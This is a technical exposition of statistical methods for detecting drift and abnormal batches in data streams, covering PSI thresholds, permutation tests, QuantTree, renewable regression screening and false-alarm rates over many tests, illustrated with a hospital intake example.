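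| Batch size | PSI reaches 0.25, no change | PSI reaches 0.25, moderate change | Threshold at level 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% | 0.17 |
| 200 | below 0.01% | 4.3% | 0.085 |
| 500 | below 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.034 |

With a fixed limit, the monitor is less likely to detect the moderate change when the batch is larger. The chi-square threshold at 500 observations would detect it almost every time. If a true PSI of 0.1 is too small to act on, the fixed limit is a reasonable tolerance for large batches, where the measured PSI is close to its true value. It is not reasonable for a batch of 50, where most of the measured PSI is noise.

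The threshold must also allow for chance variation in the reference sample. With m reference records, nm/(n + m) · PSI follows the chi-square distribution, so the hospital's threshold is 0.062. Treating the October shares as exact would give a threshold of 0.056 and a false-alarm rate of about 8% instead of 5%. If the reference sample had only 300 records, treating its shares as exact would raise the false-alarm rate to about 49%.

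The approximation breaks down when bins are nearly empty, because PSI contains a logarithm. For a batch of 50, the chi-square distribution puts the probability of a PSI of at least 0.25 at 18.7%, while the simulated rate is 23.6%. A bin that should contain five observations but has one adds 0.13 to PSI, twice what it adds to Pearson's version. If the bin has none, the logarithm is undefined. Du Pisanie and colleagues count the PSI as infinite in that case, whereas Potgieter and colleagues skip the bin, so an empty bin adds less than a bin with one observation. Software that replaces the zero with a share of 0.0001 adds 0.69, which is enough to set off an alarm on its own. With ten bins, about 5% of unchanged batches of 50 have at least one empty bin.

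Pearson's statistic has no logarithm and behaves better. Liu, Lu and Zhang (2020), in *Concept Drift Detection via Equal Intensity k-means Space Partitioning*, cite the usual advice that each bin should have an expected count above five. *Zero-disparity Distribution Synthesis* (2025) calculated the exact distribution of Pearson's statistic for equally likely bins and compared it with the chi-square curve. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions first falls below 0.02 at 77 observations with four bins, 184 with three, and 1,591 with two. Fewer bins require more observations because the statistic can then take only a few distinct values. When the reference shares are known, simulation avoids the chi-square approximation. Du Pisanie and colleagues draw many artificial batches of size n from those shares, compute the statistic for each, and use the 95th percentile as the threshold.

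Pearson's statistic can also test whether a change exceeds a set tolerance. Potgieter and colleagues allow each bin's share to move by up to δ. They take the threshold from the non-central chi-square distribution, which the statistic follows when the true shares have moved slightly, and use the worst case within the tolerance. If the hospital sorts patients into ten equally common age bands and tolerates a change of 2 percentage points in each, the threshold for n · Σₖ dₖ² / qₖ rises from 16.9 to about 36.

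Potgieter and colleagues recommend setting the tolerance δ in proportion to the standard error of a bin's share, so it shrinks as the batch grows. In their settings with ten bins, δ is 0.94 percentage points for 500 observations and 0.47 for 2,000, and the threshold for the scaled statistic is 24.4 at both sizes. The test is then the same as an ordinary chi-square test at a level of about 0.4%. It will still reject for trivial changes in a large enough sample, which the tolerance was meant to prevent. Choosing δ in advance and using the same value for every batch size would give a practical tolerance.

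### Permutation tests

MMD, LSDD and the classifier test have no simple formula that works on every dataset. A permutation test avoids the need for one. The monitor pools the m + n records, shuffles them, calls the first m "reference" and the rest "batch", and recomputes the statistic. It repeats this B times. If T₀ is the statistic for the real split and T₁, …, T_B are the shuffled ones, the p-value is

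p = (1 + number of shuffles with Tᵦ ≥ T₀) / (B + 1).

If the pooled records are exchangeable, the probability that p ≤ α is at most α for any statistic and any sample size.

1. Shuffle the pooled data once more before the test begins. Exchangeability means that this extra shuffle does not alter the joint distribution of T₀, T₁, …, T_B.
2. After the extra shuffle, the "real" order is itself a uniformly random order of the pooled records. Each later shuffle gives another uniformly random order, independent of it. Given the pooled values, T₀, T₁, …, T_B are therefore independent draws from one distribution.
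3. If there are no ties, T₀ is then equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 values, so it is among the j largest with probability j/(B + 1).
4. The p-value is at most α only when T₀ is among the j largest, where j is α(B + 1) rounded down. This has probability j/(B + 1) ≤ α. Ties can only raise the p-value.

The bound is exact when α(B + 1) is a whole number and there are no ties. For example, with B = 99 shuffles and α = 0.05, the false-alarm rate is exactly 5%.

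With B permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so a test with too few permutations can never reject at a strict level. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* ran MMD and LSDD with 100 permutations and divided the 0.05 level by 14, the number of features. The paper gives the corrected level as about 0.007, but 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The smallest possible p-value was 0.0099, so the test could not reject at either level, however large the change. Reaching 0.0036 takes at least 279 permutations. Software that doesn't add 1 to the numerator and denominator of the p-value can return zero and reject at any level. With 100 permutations, this happens on an unchanged batch with probability 1/101, almost three times the corrected level.

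The proof requires the monitor to repeat the whole calculation for every shuffle. If it chooses the bandwidth or the bins from the reference records alone, it must choose them again from each shuffled "reference". For MMD with a bandwidth chosen from the pooled data, the hospital can compute the roughly 5.4 million pairwise similarities once, because shuffling changes only which average each one belongs to. A classifier would need retraining for every shuffle, so it takes less computation to train it once on half of the data and shuffle only the labels of the other half.

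A formula gives the chance that an unchanged batch reaches a given AUC on held-out data. A fixed AUC limit has the same defect as the PSI rule, because its false alarm rate depends on the batch size. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* raised an alarm when the AUC reached 0.6. If half of the batch is held out and the reference sample is large, an unchanged batch of 50 reaches that limit about 4% of the time, and an unchanged batch of 300 less than once in 10,000 batches.

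Exchangeability fails when records depend on each other in time, and also when the two distributions match only in part. Suppose the hospital uses a permutation test on the difference in means, and tonight's values have the same mean as October's but twice the standard deviation. The shuffled batches contain mostly October values, so their means vary too little, and a two-sided test at level 0.05 rejects about 25% of the time. These rejections are correct if the hospital is testing whether the distributions are the same, but they are false alarms if it is testing only whether the means are the same. A permutation test guarantees its level only for the hypothesis that the two samples come from the same distribution.

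### QuantTree and thresholds that do not depend on the data

A permutation test has to reshuffle the data every night. *QuantTree* (Boracchi, Carrera and colleagues, 2018) introduced a histogram whose threshold can be computed before any batch arrives and without knowing the distribution of the data. To build ten bins from the October records, the algorithm picks a feature and puts the tenth of the records with the lowest or highest values of that feature into the first bin. It then picks a feature again and takes the same number from the remaining records for the next bin, repeating this until the last tenth forms the final bin.

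The threshold does not depend on the data's distribution because each cut is placed by rank. Given 3,000 independent reference values of one continuous feature, the true probability of falling below the 300th smallest has a beta distribution with parameters 300 and 2,701, whatever the distribution of the feature. This probability averages 10.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.55 percentage points. The same argument applies to each later cut on the records that remain. Together, the ten probabilities follow a Dirichlet distribution that depends only on the reference size and the chosen shares.

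The monitor's designer can therefore simulate the test without any patient data. Each round draws ten bin probabilities from the Dirichlet distribution, uses them to draw counts for 300 simulated patients, and computes the statistic, such as the total variation ½ Σₖ |pₖ − qₖ|. After many rounds, the 95th percentile of the simulated statistics is the threshold at level 0.05. Any monitor with the same reference size, batch size and bin shares can use the same threshold. A stricter level uses a higher percentile, which takes more rounds to estimate.

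The guarantee holds only if the records are independent and the features are continuous. The features must be continuous because the algorithm cannot cut off a tenth of the records on a yes-or-no feature. The batch must also be the size the table assumes. When all bins have equal shares, the statistic takes only certain values, so the achieved false-alarm rate may differ from the target.

The bins also limit power, because a histogram does not show changes within a bin. If the mean of a normally distributed feature with standard deviation 1 moves from 0 to 0.5, a bin centred on 0.25 gains as much probability on one side as it loses on the other, so its expected count stays the same. Liu and colleagues show an example of this problem and propose bins based on clusters in the data, with Pearson's test on the counts. *Kernel QuantTree*, by Stucchi, Rizzo and colleagues, replaces the straight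 cuts with compact regions that follow the data. It keeps the universal thresholds, and rotating or shifting the whole dataset does not affect its monitor.

### Batches with several normal conditions

QuantTree assumes that every unchanged batch comes from a single distribution. The hospital's Saturday batches break this assumption because they include more children than the October mixture of days, even when nothing is wrong. Stucchi, Magri and colleagues extend QuantTree to handle this case in *Multimodal Batch-Wise Change Detection*. Their extension is called MultiModal QuantTree (MMQT), and they call each normal condition a modality.

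MMQT needs a reference sample of many batches. It builds one QuantTree histogram from all the records and describes each batch by the share of its records in each of the ten (generally K) bins. K-means clustering groups batches with similar shares, and the centre of each group becomes the reference histogram of one modality. Because the bins were cut using records from all modalities, a correction adjusts each modality's shares. The correction matters most when there are few reference batches. Each modality has its own threshold, set by simulation. MMQT assigns a new batch to the modality with the nearest centre and raises an alarm if the batch's total variation from that centre exceeds the modality's threshold.

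The number of modalities is usually unknown, so MMQT starts with one and adds more until its false-alarm rate on the reference batches is at or below the target. On synthetic data with 4 or 16 features, this procedure found the right number in most cases. However, it treats every unusual group of reference batches as normal. If October included two days with a faulty thermometer, those days could become their own modality, and MMQT would then fail to flag the same fault in December.

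Stucchi and colleagues compared MMQT with detectors that set a single threshold by resampling the reference batches. On synthetic data with four modalities, those detectors had about the right false-alarm rate on average but the wrong rate for individual modalities. MMQT's rate was near its 5% target for each modality. On vibration data from an electric motor running at three speeds, only MMQT controlled its false-alarm rate. With 32 or more features and only 64 bins, however, MMQT underestimated the number of modalities and its false-alarm rate exceeded the target. Stucchi and colleagues acknowledge that MMQT does not compensate for assigning a batch to the wrong modality.

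The assignment reduces the test's power, and changing the threshold cannot restore it. MMQT does not use the day of the week, so a Monday batch with as many children as a normal Saturday would raise no alarm, even if the cause were an outbreak at a school. When the hospital knows which condition applies, it does better to compare a Monday batch with data from other Mondays.

### Permuting prediction losses

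All of these methods can be applied to inputs, outputs or labels. In *Concept Drift Detection Through Resampling* (2014), Harel, Crammer and colleagues instead used a permutation test to detect changes in a model's loss. They pointed out that a broken sensor doesn't matter if the model barely uses it.

Their test takes the data in time order and splits it into a long training window and a short test window that follows it. It trains a model on the first window and records its average loss on the second. Then it pools the two windows, shuffles them, splits them into parts of the same sizes, trains a new model on the first part, and records its loss on the second. It repeats this P times, where P is 100 or more. If the relation between inputs and labels changed at the boundary, the model trained on the ordered data has seen only the old relation and does badly. The shuffled models have seen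 some of both and do better. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose loss is at least R − Δ) / (P + 1),

where R is the loss on the ordered split and Δ ≥ 0 is a tolerance. If the test does not reject, the test window joins the training window and the next window takes its place.

With Δ = 0 this is an ordinary permutation test, and its level is exact if the records are exchangeable. But Harel and colleagues state a wider null hypothesis, which allows any change that leaves the average loss within Δ, and they note that the records are then only approximately exchangeable. As with the two means above, tonight's losses could have the same average as before but vary more, and the test would reject too often. They also prove a bound on the difference between the ordered loss and the average shuffled loss, for learning algorithms whose output changes little when one training record changes.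 This bound could serve as a threshold, but they consider it conservative and prefer the permutation test.

The evaluation compared the test with DDM, STEPD and EDDM, a variant of DDM. In one experiment, a linear classifier predicted which newsgroup documents a simulated user would like, and at each of ten change points the user reversed about a third of these preferences. The permutation test used a significance level of 0.01 and 500 shuffles. Over 50 repetitions, it found 95% of the changes within 100 documents, and 92% of its alarms were correct. DDM found 67% of the changes, and 24% of its alarms were correct. For STEPD, both figures were 51%. A classifier retrained after each alarm from the permutation test had an error rate of 19%, as good as one retrained at the true change points. Without retraining, the error rate was 38%.

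The number of false alarms fits the theory. If the changes came every 1,000 documents and the test window was 100 long, each stream had about 100 windows without a change, so a test at level 0.01 should give about one false alarm per stream. A precision of 92% corresponds to about 0.8 false alarms. The comparison with the other detectors is less informative, because any alarm more than 100 documents after a change counted as false, which penalizes slower methods. Harel and colleagues also put the documents in random order, which guarantees independence within each period.

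A variant for gradual change keeps the training window fixed when the evidence of drift is suggestive but not conclusive, and tests the next window against that same training window. When the user's preferences changed over 400 documents, this variant missed the change in 5 of 100 streams, the basic version in 14, and DDM in 42.

The main drawback is computation, since every test requires P rounds of training. The hospital can avoid this retraining because its classifier is already trained and stays fixed between updates. It can compute the classifier's loss on each of the 3,000 October patients and the 300 patients in the latest labelled batch, then shuffle those 3,300 losses. As with confidence scores, this is valid only if the October patients were not in the classifier's training data.

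## Screening batches against a fitted model: the test of Lan Luo, Ling Zhou and Peter Song

The permutation test on losses suits a classifier that stays fixed. Many analysts instead keep re-estimating a regression model as data arrive, to learn how strongly each input affects the outcome. Each night, the hospital group might update its estimate of how much a degree of fever raises the odds of influenza. If the laboratory mixes up one day's samples, updating with that batch permanently distorts the estimate. Lan Luo, Ling Zhou and Peter Song (2022), in *Real-Time Regression Analysis of Streaming Clustered Data With Possible Abnormal Data Batches*, proposed a test that screens each batch before the update. They call a batch abnormal if its regression parameters differ from those of the main model, so a batch with unusual inputs is still normal if the outcome depends on them in the same way.

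### Regression on clusters, with only summaries kept

The method is for clustered data. A cluster is a group of observations whose outcomes may be correlated, such as a family that arrives with the same virus or the occupants of one car. Different clusters are independent. For member k of a cluster, with inputs xₖ, the model gives the average outcome as

μₖ = h(xₖ · β),

where β holds p coefficients and h is a known function. In logistic regression, h turns xₖ · β into a probability. The model does not describe how outcomes within a cluster depend on each other. The analyst only chooses a working correlation, which is a guess at that dependence and may be wrong.

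The method builds on quadratic inference functions, which Qu, Lindsay and Li introduced in 2000. These write the inverse of the working correlation matrix as a combination of known basis matrices. If all pairs in a cluster are equally correlated, two basis matrices are enough: M₁, the identity matrix, and M₂, which has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere. For each cluster, the extended score vector stacks one block of p numbers per basis matrix:

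Dᵀ A^(−1/2) Mₛ A^(−1/2) (y − μ), for s = 1, 2.

The vector y holds the cluster's outcomes, A is the diagonal matrix of their variances, and D is the matrix of derivatives of μ with respect to β. In logistic regression, the first block multiplies each member's inputs by that member's own residual, yₖ − μₖ, and sums the results. The second block multiplies each member's inputs by the other members' residuals, up to a scale factor.

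With five coefficients and two basis matrices, the vector has ten entries. At the true β each entry averages zero, even if the working correlation is wrong. But ten equations in five unknowns usually have no exact solution in a finite sample, so the estimate is the β that minimizes

Q(β) = g(β)ᵀ C(β)⁻¹ g(β),

where g(β) is the sum of the score vectors over all clusters and C(β) estimates the covariance matrix of that sum. Q measures how far the ten sums are from zero, relative to their chance variation.

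Minimizing Q over a whole stream requires every old record, because g must be recalculated for each trial value of β. Renewable estimation, which Lan Luo and Song introduced in 2020 for unclustered data, avoids this with a linear approximation. The program stores the current estimate β̃, the accumulated score g̃, the negative derivative matrix G̃ of that score, and the accumulated covariance matrix C̃. When a batch arrives, the program approximates the old data's score at a trial β as g̃ + G̃(β̃ − β). It adds the exact score of the new batch, solves for β, updates the four summaries and deletes the records. With five coefficients and two basis matrices, this means storing 165 numbers, however long the stream is.

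Lan Luo and colleagues prove that the renewable estimate has the same limiting distribution as an estimate computed from all the data at once. The proof requires independent clusters and a correct model for the average outcome. It also requires a large first batch or, if every batch is small, two further conditions on the matrices. In a simulation with a million clusters in 10,000 batches, both estimates of a logistic model had an average absolute error of 0.00082. The renewable method took 47 seconds and the full-data method took 857 seconds.

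### Building the test

The theorem also assumes that every batch shares the same β, which the screening test checks. The test uses the first batch as its reference and assumes that this batch is normal. Its null hypothesis is that a single β makes the extended score average zero in both the reference batch and the new batch.

1. The program writes the quadratic form Q₁(β) for the reference batch and Q_b(β) for new batch b, each with its own covariance matrix C₁ or C_b.
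2. It adds them: Λ(β) = Q₁(β) + Q_b(β). There is no cross term because the batches are independent.
3. It finds the single β that makes Λ smallest.
4. It compares this smallest value with a chi-square distribution that has rank(C₁) + rank(C_b) − p degrees of freedom.
5. If the value reaches the cutoff, the program skips the batch and leaves the estimate and all summaries as they were. Otherwise it performs the renewable update.

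With five coefficients, two basis matrices and full rank, each batch gives ten standardized, roughly normal sums. At the true β, a quadratic form in these sums follows a chi-square distribution with ten degrees of freedom. Two batches give 20, and choosing the five coefficients to minimize the total removes five. The test therefore has 15 degrees of freedom, and its cutoff at level 0.05 is 25.0.

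The reference batch gives only an estimate of the normal coefficients, so the test fits β to both batches jointly, which allows for chance error in both. This requires recalculating Q₁ at new values of β, so the program has to keep the raw records of the reference batch. An organization that is not allowed to store individual records would have to replace Q₁ with an approximation computed from summaries.

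The 15 degrees of freedom split into three parts of five. Fitting each batch separately gives minimum values of Q₁ and Q_b that each follow a chi-square distribution with five degrees of freedom. These two parts measure how well the model fits each batch. The third part measures how much worse the fit becomes when both batches must share the same coefficients. When only the coefficients change, the first two parts add only noise. A test on the third part alone would have about 94% power to detect a change in the coefficients that the 15-degree test detects with 80% power.

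The power depends on the sizes of both batches. If the coefficients differ by δ, the statistic follows a non-central chi-square distribution with non-centrality

λ = n₁n_b / (n₁ + n_b) · δᵀJδ,

where n₁ and n_b are the numbers of clusters and J is the information about β in one cluster. Lan Luo and colleagues give a larger value, which amounts to (n₁ + n_b) · δᵀJδ, but this ignores the fact that the fitted β can move towards the new batch. For batches of equal size, their value is four times too large. It would imply a power above 95% for a change that the test found only 40% of the time in their own simulations with 50 clusters per batch. They also state that the power approaches 1 as n₁ + n_b grows. By the formula above, both batches have to grow, because enlarging only the reference never raises λ beyond n_b · δᵀJδ.

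### False alarms and power in simulations

In a 2021 preprint, Luo, Zhou and Song measured how often their test rejected in 500 simulated streams of 100 batches. The model had five coefficients, every cluster had five members, and one coefficient was shifted in two of the batches. At level 0.05, the test rejected between 5.0% and 5.4% of the unchanged batches, with 50 to 400 clusters per batch. At level 0.01, it rejected 0.7% with 50 clusters per batch and 1.3% with 400. The chi-square approximation is therefore good at ordinary levels, but it is less accurate at level 0.001, where the measured rate ranged from 0.03% to 0.16%.

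For a shift of 0.5 at level 0.05, the power was 40% with 50 clusters per batch, 79% with 100 and 99% with 200. For a shift of 1.0, it was 95% with 50 clusters and 100% with more. For a shift of 0.5 and 50 clusters, the preprint reports a power of 13.8% at level 0.01 and 24.0% at level 0.001. At least one of these two figures must be a misprint, because a stricter test can't reject more often on the same data.

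Lan Luo and colleagues also measured how screening affects the regression estimates. They simulated 10,000 clusters, including two abnormal batches, and measured the coverage, which is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true coefficient.

| Level of the screening test | 50 clusters per batch | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screening | 93.2% | 83.8% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 85.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% | 93.4% |
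| 5% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| 1% | 92.0% | 94.2% | 95.6% | 95.8% |
| 0.1% | 90.6% | 94.0% | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| 0.0005% | 89.0% | 88.2% | 88.6% | 95.2% |

Without screening, coverage falls to 3.0% at 400 clusters per batch. (The article's text places this fall at 200 clusters, but its table gives 53.4% for that size.) As the batch size rises from 50 to 400 clusters, two batches go from 1% to 8% of the data. The average error of the estimate grows from 0.012 to 0.057, while its standard error stays near 0.015, so at 400 clusters the interval is centred almost four standard errors from the truth. An error of 0.057 from 8% of the data corresponds to a shift of about 0.7 in the coefficient, which lies between the two shifts in the preprint.

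The article reports the share of data that the test kept, which indicates how many batches it discarded by mistake. With 100 clusters per batch, there are 100 batches, and the test examines 97 unchanged ones and the two abnormal ones. At level 0.05, it should discard about 4.9 unchanged batches. If it also catches both abnormal batches, it should keep 93.1% of the data, close to the reported 93.3%. At level 0.01, the expected share is 97.0%, but the test kept 97.6%. It therefore caught only about 1.4 of the two abnormal batches on average, a power of roughly 70%. At the strictest level, 0.0005%, it kept 99.2%, which implies a power of about 40%.

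The first row of the table is hard to compare with the others. With 50 clusters per batch, the strictest level kept 99.9% of the data, so its coverage should be almost the same as without screening, but it is 89.0%, compared with 93.2% without screening. The standard errors are also about 50% larger without screening, although screening can only remove data. The two sets of results probably come from different settings, such as different coefficients, so comparisons between levels of the test are safer.

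Lan Luo and colleagues recommend a level such as 0.05 for fast streams, because a missed abnormal batch does more harm than a discarded good one. Losing 5% of the data increases the standard error by only about 2.5%. But in their simulations, the average error was smaller at level 0.01 than at 0.05 for all four batch sizes, and coverage was at least as good. Their advice would suit smaller shifts, which a test at level 0.01 would often miss. It also suits someone protecting an estimate better than someone who has to investigate each alarm, because for the investigator a false alarm does much more harm than losing 1% of a year's data.

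When batches are small, screening at a level that discards many good batches also makes the confidence intervals too narrow. At level 0.10 with 50 clusters per batch, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.021 across simulated streams, but the standard error formula gave 0.010. At level 0.05, the figures were 0.012 and 0.010. This is probably because the test keeps batches that resemble the reference batch. When the reference batch is unusual by chance, the remaining batches share some of its error, and the usual formula does not account for this selection.

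### A reference that moves with the stream

The test can instead compare each batch with the one before it. Lan Luo and colleagues tried this on 500 simulated streams of 100 batches, with 100 clusters in each batch, where batches 25 and 26 were abnormal. False alarms became more frequent once an abnormal batch became the reference. When the test compares batch 27, which is normal, with batch 26, it detects a real difference but discards the wrong batch. It is also likely to accept batch 26, because batch 25 has the same fault. With the first batch as a fixed reference, the false-alarm rate was not inflated.

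They therefore advise against changing the reference often, and suggest merging several normal batches into a larger reference when the first one is small. This works only if the reference is normal. If the laboratory mixed up its samples on the first day, a test with a fixed reference would reject each good batch with high probability and accept later batches with the same fault. The test cannot detect a faulty reference, so the hospital has to check the first batch by other means.

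### Twenty-eight quarters of car crashes

Lan Luo and colleagues applied the method to a US database of car crashes from 2009 to 2015. It has 18,832 vehicles with 26,330 occupants, and each vehicle is a cluster. The outcome is whether an occupant had a moderate or severe injury. The inputs include the driver's age group, seat belt use, speed limit and drug use. Each of the 28 quarters is one batch, and the first is the reference.

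At level 0.01, the test flagged only the eighth batch, from the last quarter of 2010. Season alone doesn't explain this, because the test didn't flag the last quarters of the other six years. The preprint lists the coefficients with and without the flagged batch's 675 vehicles. None changed by more than 0.02, and the largest change, in the intercept, was about a fifth of its standard error. The coefficient for seat belts went from −1.15 to −1.14.

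A single flag is weak evidence that something was wrong. Even if nothing changed in seven years, 27 independent tests at level 0.01 would produce at least one false flag with probability 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%. The tests are not quite independent because they all use the same reference batch, so false flags cluster in some streams and the probability of at least one is slightly lower. Chance would be a good explanation if the eighth batch's p-value were 0.009, but a p-value of 0.00001 would be hard to explain by chance among 27 tests.

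### What the level covers

The level bounds the per-batch false-alarm rate only approximately, because the chi-square distribution is a large-sample limit. The approximation needs many clusters in both the reference batch and the new batch.

The false alarm rate is also an average over all the reference batches the hospital could have drawn, but it has only one. The smallest value of Q₁ is part of every night's statistic and never changes. Suppose there are five coefficients and 15 degrees of freedom. In one reference batch out of 20, this value is at least 11.1 by chance. The other two parts then need to total only 13.9 for an alarm, which happens on about 18% of unchanged nights. In another one out of 20, the value is below 1.1, and the rate falls to about 1%. The remedy is to subtract the value from the statistic and use ten degrees of freedom, with a cutoff of 18.3. Enlarging the reference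 batch does not help, because the smallest value of Q₁ follows the same distribution whatever the batch's size.

The test can reject unchanged batches if the regression model is wrong. Suppose the risk of influenza rises with temperature up to 39°C and then levels off, but the model assumes it keeps rising. The five coefficients can bring five of the ten averages to zero, but usually not all ten, so Λ is too large in every comparison. If the misfit adds 5 to the statistic on average when both batches have 100 clusters, a test at level 0.05 rejects about 22% of unchanged batches. With 400 clusters in each, the misfit adds 20 and the test rejects about 83%. If a monitor discards most batches from the start, the cause may therefore be the model rather than the stream. Before using the test, the hospital should fit the reference batch alone and check that the smallest value of Q₁ is plausible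 for a chi-square variable with five degrees of freedom. Using only the part of the statistic that compares the coefficients would avoid most of this problem. For data without clusters, the second block of the score disappears and only that part remains.

The null hypothesis does not restrict the distribution of the inputs, so if the regression model is correct, the score still averages zero under covariate shift and the test has no power beyond its level. If the model is wrong, covariate shift can cause a rejection, because the best-fitting coefficients of a wrong model depend on which inputs are common. The test also misses any change that leaves the average outcome for given inputs the same. For example, it would miss influenza starting to spread more within families while each patient's own risk stayed the same.

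The rule for handling a rejected batch assumes that abnormal batches are rare exceptions. If the laboratory switches permanently to a more sensitive test, every later batch differs from the reference. With high power, the program discards all of them and keeps reporting the old coefficients. With moderate power, the problem is harder to notice. At a power of 79%, 100 batches from before the change and 100 from after it would leave about 95 old ones and 21 new ones in the fit. The coefficients would then describe neither period, and their standard errors would not reflect this. The algorithm has no rule for deciding that the stream has changed permanently, so a person has to notice a run of rejections.

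### Later versions for other kinds of regression

According to Cao and Wang (2026), in *Renewable Online Expectile Regression for Heterogeneous Streaming Data with Abnormal Batches*, Wang, Zhang and Gai (2025) extended this kind of monitoring to quantile regression, which models a chosen quantile of the outcome, such as the median, instead of the average. Wang and Lin (2026), in *Renewable Estimation and Heterogeneity Detection Under Heterogeneous Estimating Equation Settings*, extended it to estimating equations, a wider class of methods that choose coefficients by setting a score to zero.

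Cao and Wang use expectile regression. An expectile is like an average but can weight errors above and below it differently. At τ = 0.5 it is the ordinary average, and at τ = 0.25 errors below the fitted value count three times as much as errors above it. Fitting several expectiles shows whether an input affects low outcomes differently from high ones.

Their test is a score test. It evaluates the average score of the new batch at the reference coefficients β₀ and computes

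Λ = n · ḡ(β₀)ᵀ Ĉ⁻¹ ḡ(β₀),

where n is the batch size, ḡ is the average score and Ĉ is the estimated covariance matrix of a single observation's score. If the batch follows the reference model, Λ has approximately a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. The test needs no regression on the new batch and no records from the reference, so it is cheaper than the test by Lan Luo and colleagues.

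However, the true β₀ is unknown, so the version that discards abnormal batches substitutes the estimate from the first batch, which has N observations. Cao and Wang justify this by noting that the estimate converges to β₀ as N grows. But the chi-square distribution also requires the estimate's error to be small compared with the chance variation of the new batch. Whether it is small enough depends on the ratio of the two batch sizes.

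1. The average score of the new batch at the true β₀ has covariance C/n.
2. The error in the estimate shifts this score by an amount with covariance C/N, if inputs and errors have the same distribution in both batches.
3. The two are independent, so the total covariance is C/n · (1 + n/N).
4. The statistic divides by C/n only, and is therefore about 1 + n/N times a chi-square variable.

With five coefficients, the cutoff at level 0.05 is 11.07. When n = N, the statistic is twice a chi-square variable and exceeds the cutoff 35% of the time. For the hospital, with 3,000 reference records and 300 in a batch, the factor is 1.1 instead of 2, and the statistic exceeds the cutoff about 7% of the time. Dividing the statistic by 1 + n/N corrects this when the inputs have not changed.

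One set of simulations by Cao and Wang used a first batch of 300 observations, later batches of 200 and four coefficients. In that setting, a test at level 0.05 would discard about 22% of unchanged batches, but they do not state the level they used. In another set, with simple models, they report that the share of data kept closely matched the true share of normal data. If all batches were the same size, this would be impossible at level 0.05, because the test would discard about 31% of normal batches. They must have used a much stricter level or a much larger first batch. A strict level would have done little harm there, because the abnormal batches had very different coefficients and were easy to recognize.

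### Weighting batches instead of discarding them

A yes-or-no decision works poorly for batches that differ only slightly from the reference, so Cao and Wang offer a second version that weights each batch by γ, the p-value of the score test. In effect, the update gives weight γ to the batch's actual outcomes and 1 − γ to the outcomes that the current model would predict. A batch with a p-value near zero therefore leaves the estimate almost unchanged.

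If the coefficients of batch t differ from the reference by ηₜ, the bias of the estimate after N observations is approximately

(1/N) · Σₜ nₜ γₜ ηₜ.

The formula assumes that errors in earlier estimates are negligible. This is doubtful if a change lasts, because the weighted version tests each batch against the running estimate rather than the first batch's estimate. Every changed batch that gets some weight moves the running estimate towards the new coefficients, so the next changed batch fits it better and gets more weight, as in the design where the reference moves with the stream. However, the running estimate is based on more and more data, so the inflation factor 1 + n/N shrinks towards 1.

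Weighting also loses information when there is no drift. The p-value of an unchanged batch is about equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so such batches get an average weight of only about one half.

The table gives the mean squared error of one coefficient, in units of 0.01, from simulations of 100,000 observations in batches of 200. In the columns for difficult errors, the errors are heavy-tailed and their spread depends on the inputs.

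| Abnormal batches | Discarding, normal errors | Weighting, normal errors | Discarding, difficult errors | Weighting, difficult errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of batches, very different coefficients | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.127 | 0.144 |
| 30% of batches, slightly different coefficients | 0.088 | 0.035 | 0.214 | 0.245 |
| Gradual drift that later reverses | 0.092 | 0.016 | 0.768 | 0.240 |

Discarding is better when the abnormal batches are obvious, and performs almost as well as a version that is told in advance which batches are abnormal. Weighting is much better under gradual drift, where the test detects too few of the changed batches. For slight differences, which method is better depends on the distribution of the errors. With normal errors, weighting also loses most of its advantage as batches grow, because the test then has enough power. At 2,000 observations per batch, the error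 for slight differences is 0.010 with discarding and 0.008 with weighting.

Both versions sometimes did worse than an update without screening, although Cao and Wang conclude that both improve on it greatly. With difficult errors, 10% abnormal batches and 200 observations per batch, the mean squared error of another coefficient was 0.216 without screening, 0.257 with discarding and 0.425 with weighting. A likely cause is that heavy tails make the covariance matrix in the score test unreliable in small batches. The test then misses some abnormal batches, and in the simulations with these settings, discarding kept a larger share of the data than was actually normal. Replacing the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, reduced the problem for most coefficients.

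Their example with real data uses 5,875 voice recordings from 42 people with Parkinson's disease to predict a score for the severity of the disease. The first batch contains all patients' recordings from the first ten days, and each patient's later recordings form another batch. Both versions predicted the held-out final days better than the update without screening. Because each later batch comes from a single patient, the test finds people who differ from the average patient rather than occasional faults in a common process, and the estimates for individual patients varied a great deal. The chi-square distribution also requires independent recordings, and recordings from one person are not independent. The better predictions are evidence that the weights and discards are useful, but the level of the test has no clear meaning on these data.

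## False alarms over many batches and many features

A nightly monitor runs about 30 tests a month for each feature, close to the 27 tests on the car-crash data, and it often tests several features. False alarms accumulate even if every test is valid.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose nothing changes and the hospital's nightly tests are independent. Each night passes without a false alarm with probability 1 − α, so the chance of at least one false alarm in m nights is

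1 − (1 − α)^m.

At α = 0.05 and m = 30, the probability of at least one false alarm is 78.5%. The average run length, the expected time to the first false alarm, is 1/α, or 20 nights. A few long waits raise this average, and the first false alarm comes by night 14 more than half the time.

Testing several features increases the chance of a false alarm. If the intake record has 14 features and the hospital tests each one separately at level 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm per night is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The average run length falls to about two nights.

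These figures assume that the features are independent. If all 14 were copies of one measurement, the nightly chance of a false alarm would be 5%. Under any dependence, the chance is at most 14 · 0.05 = 70%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound).

### Four error rates

The hospital can limit false alarms in four ways. The table gives an example of each for a year of 365 independent tests.

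| Error rate | Example target | What happens if nothing changes | Level per night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-batch false-alarm rate | 5% | about 18 false alarms a year | 0.05 |
| Average run length | 365 nights | one false alarm a year on average | 0.0027 |
| Stream-wide false-alarm probability | 5% over the year | no false alarm in 19 years out of 20 | 0.00014 |
| False discovery rate | 5% of alarms | at most a 5% chance of any alarm | varies |

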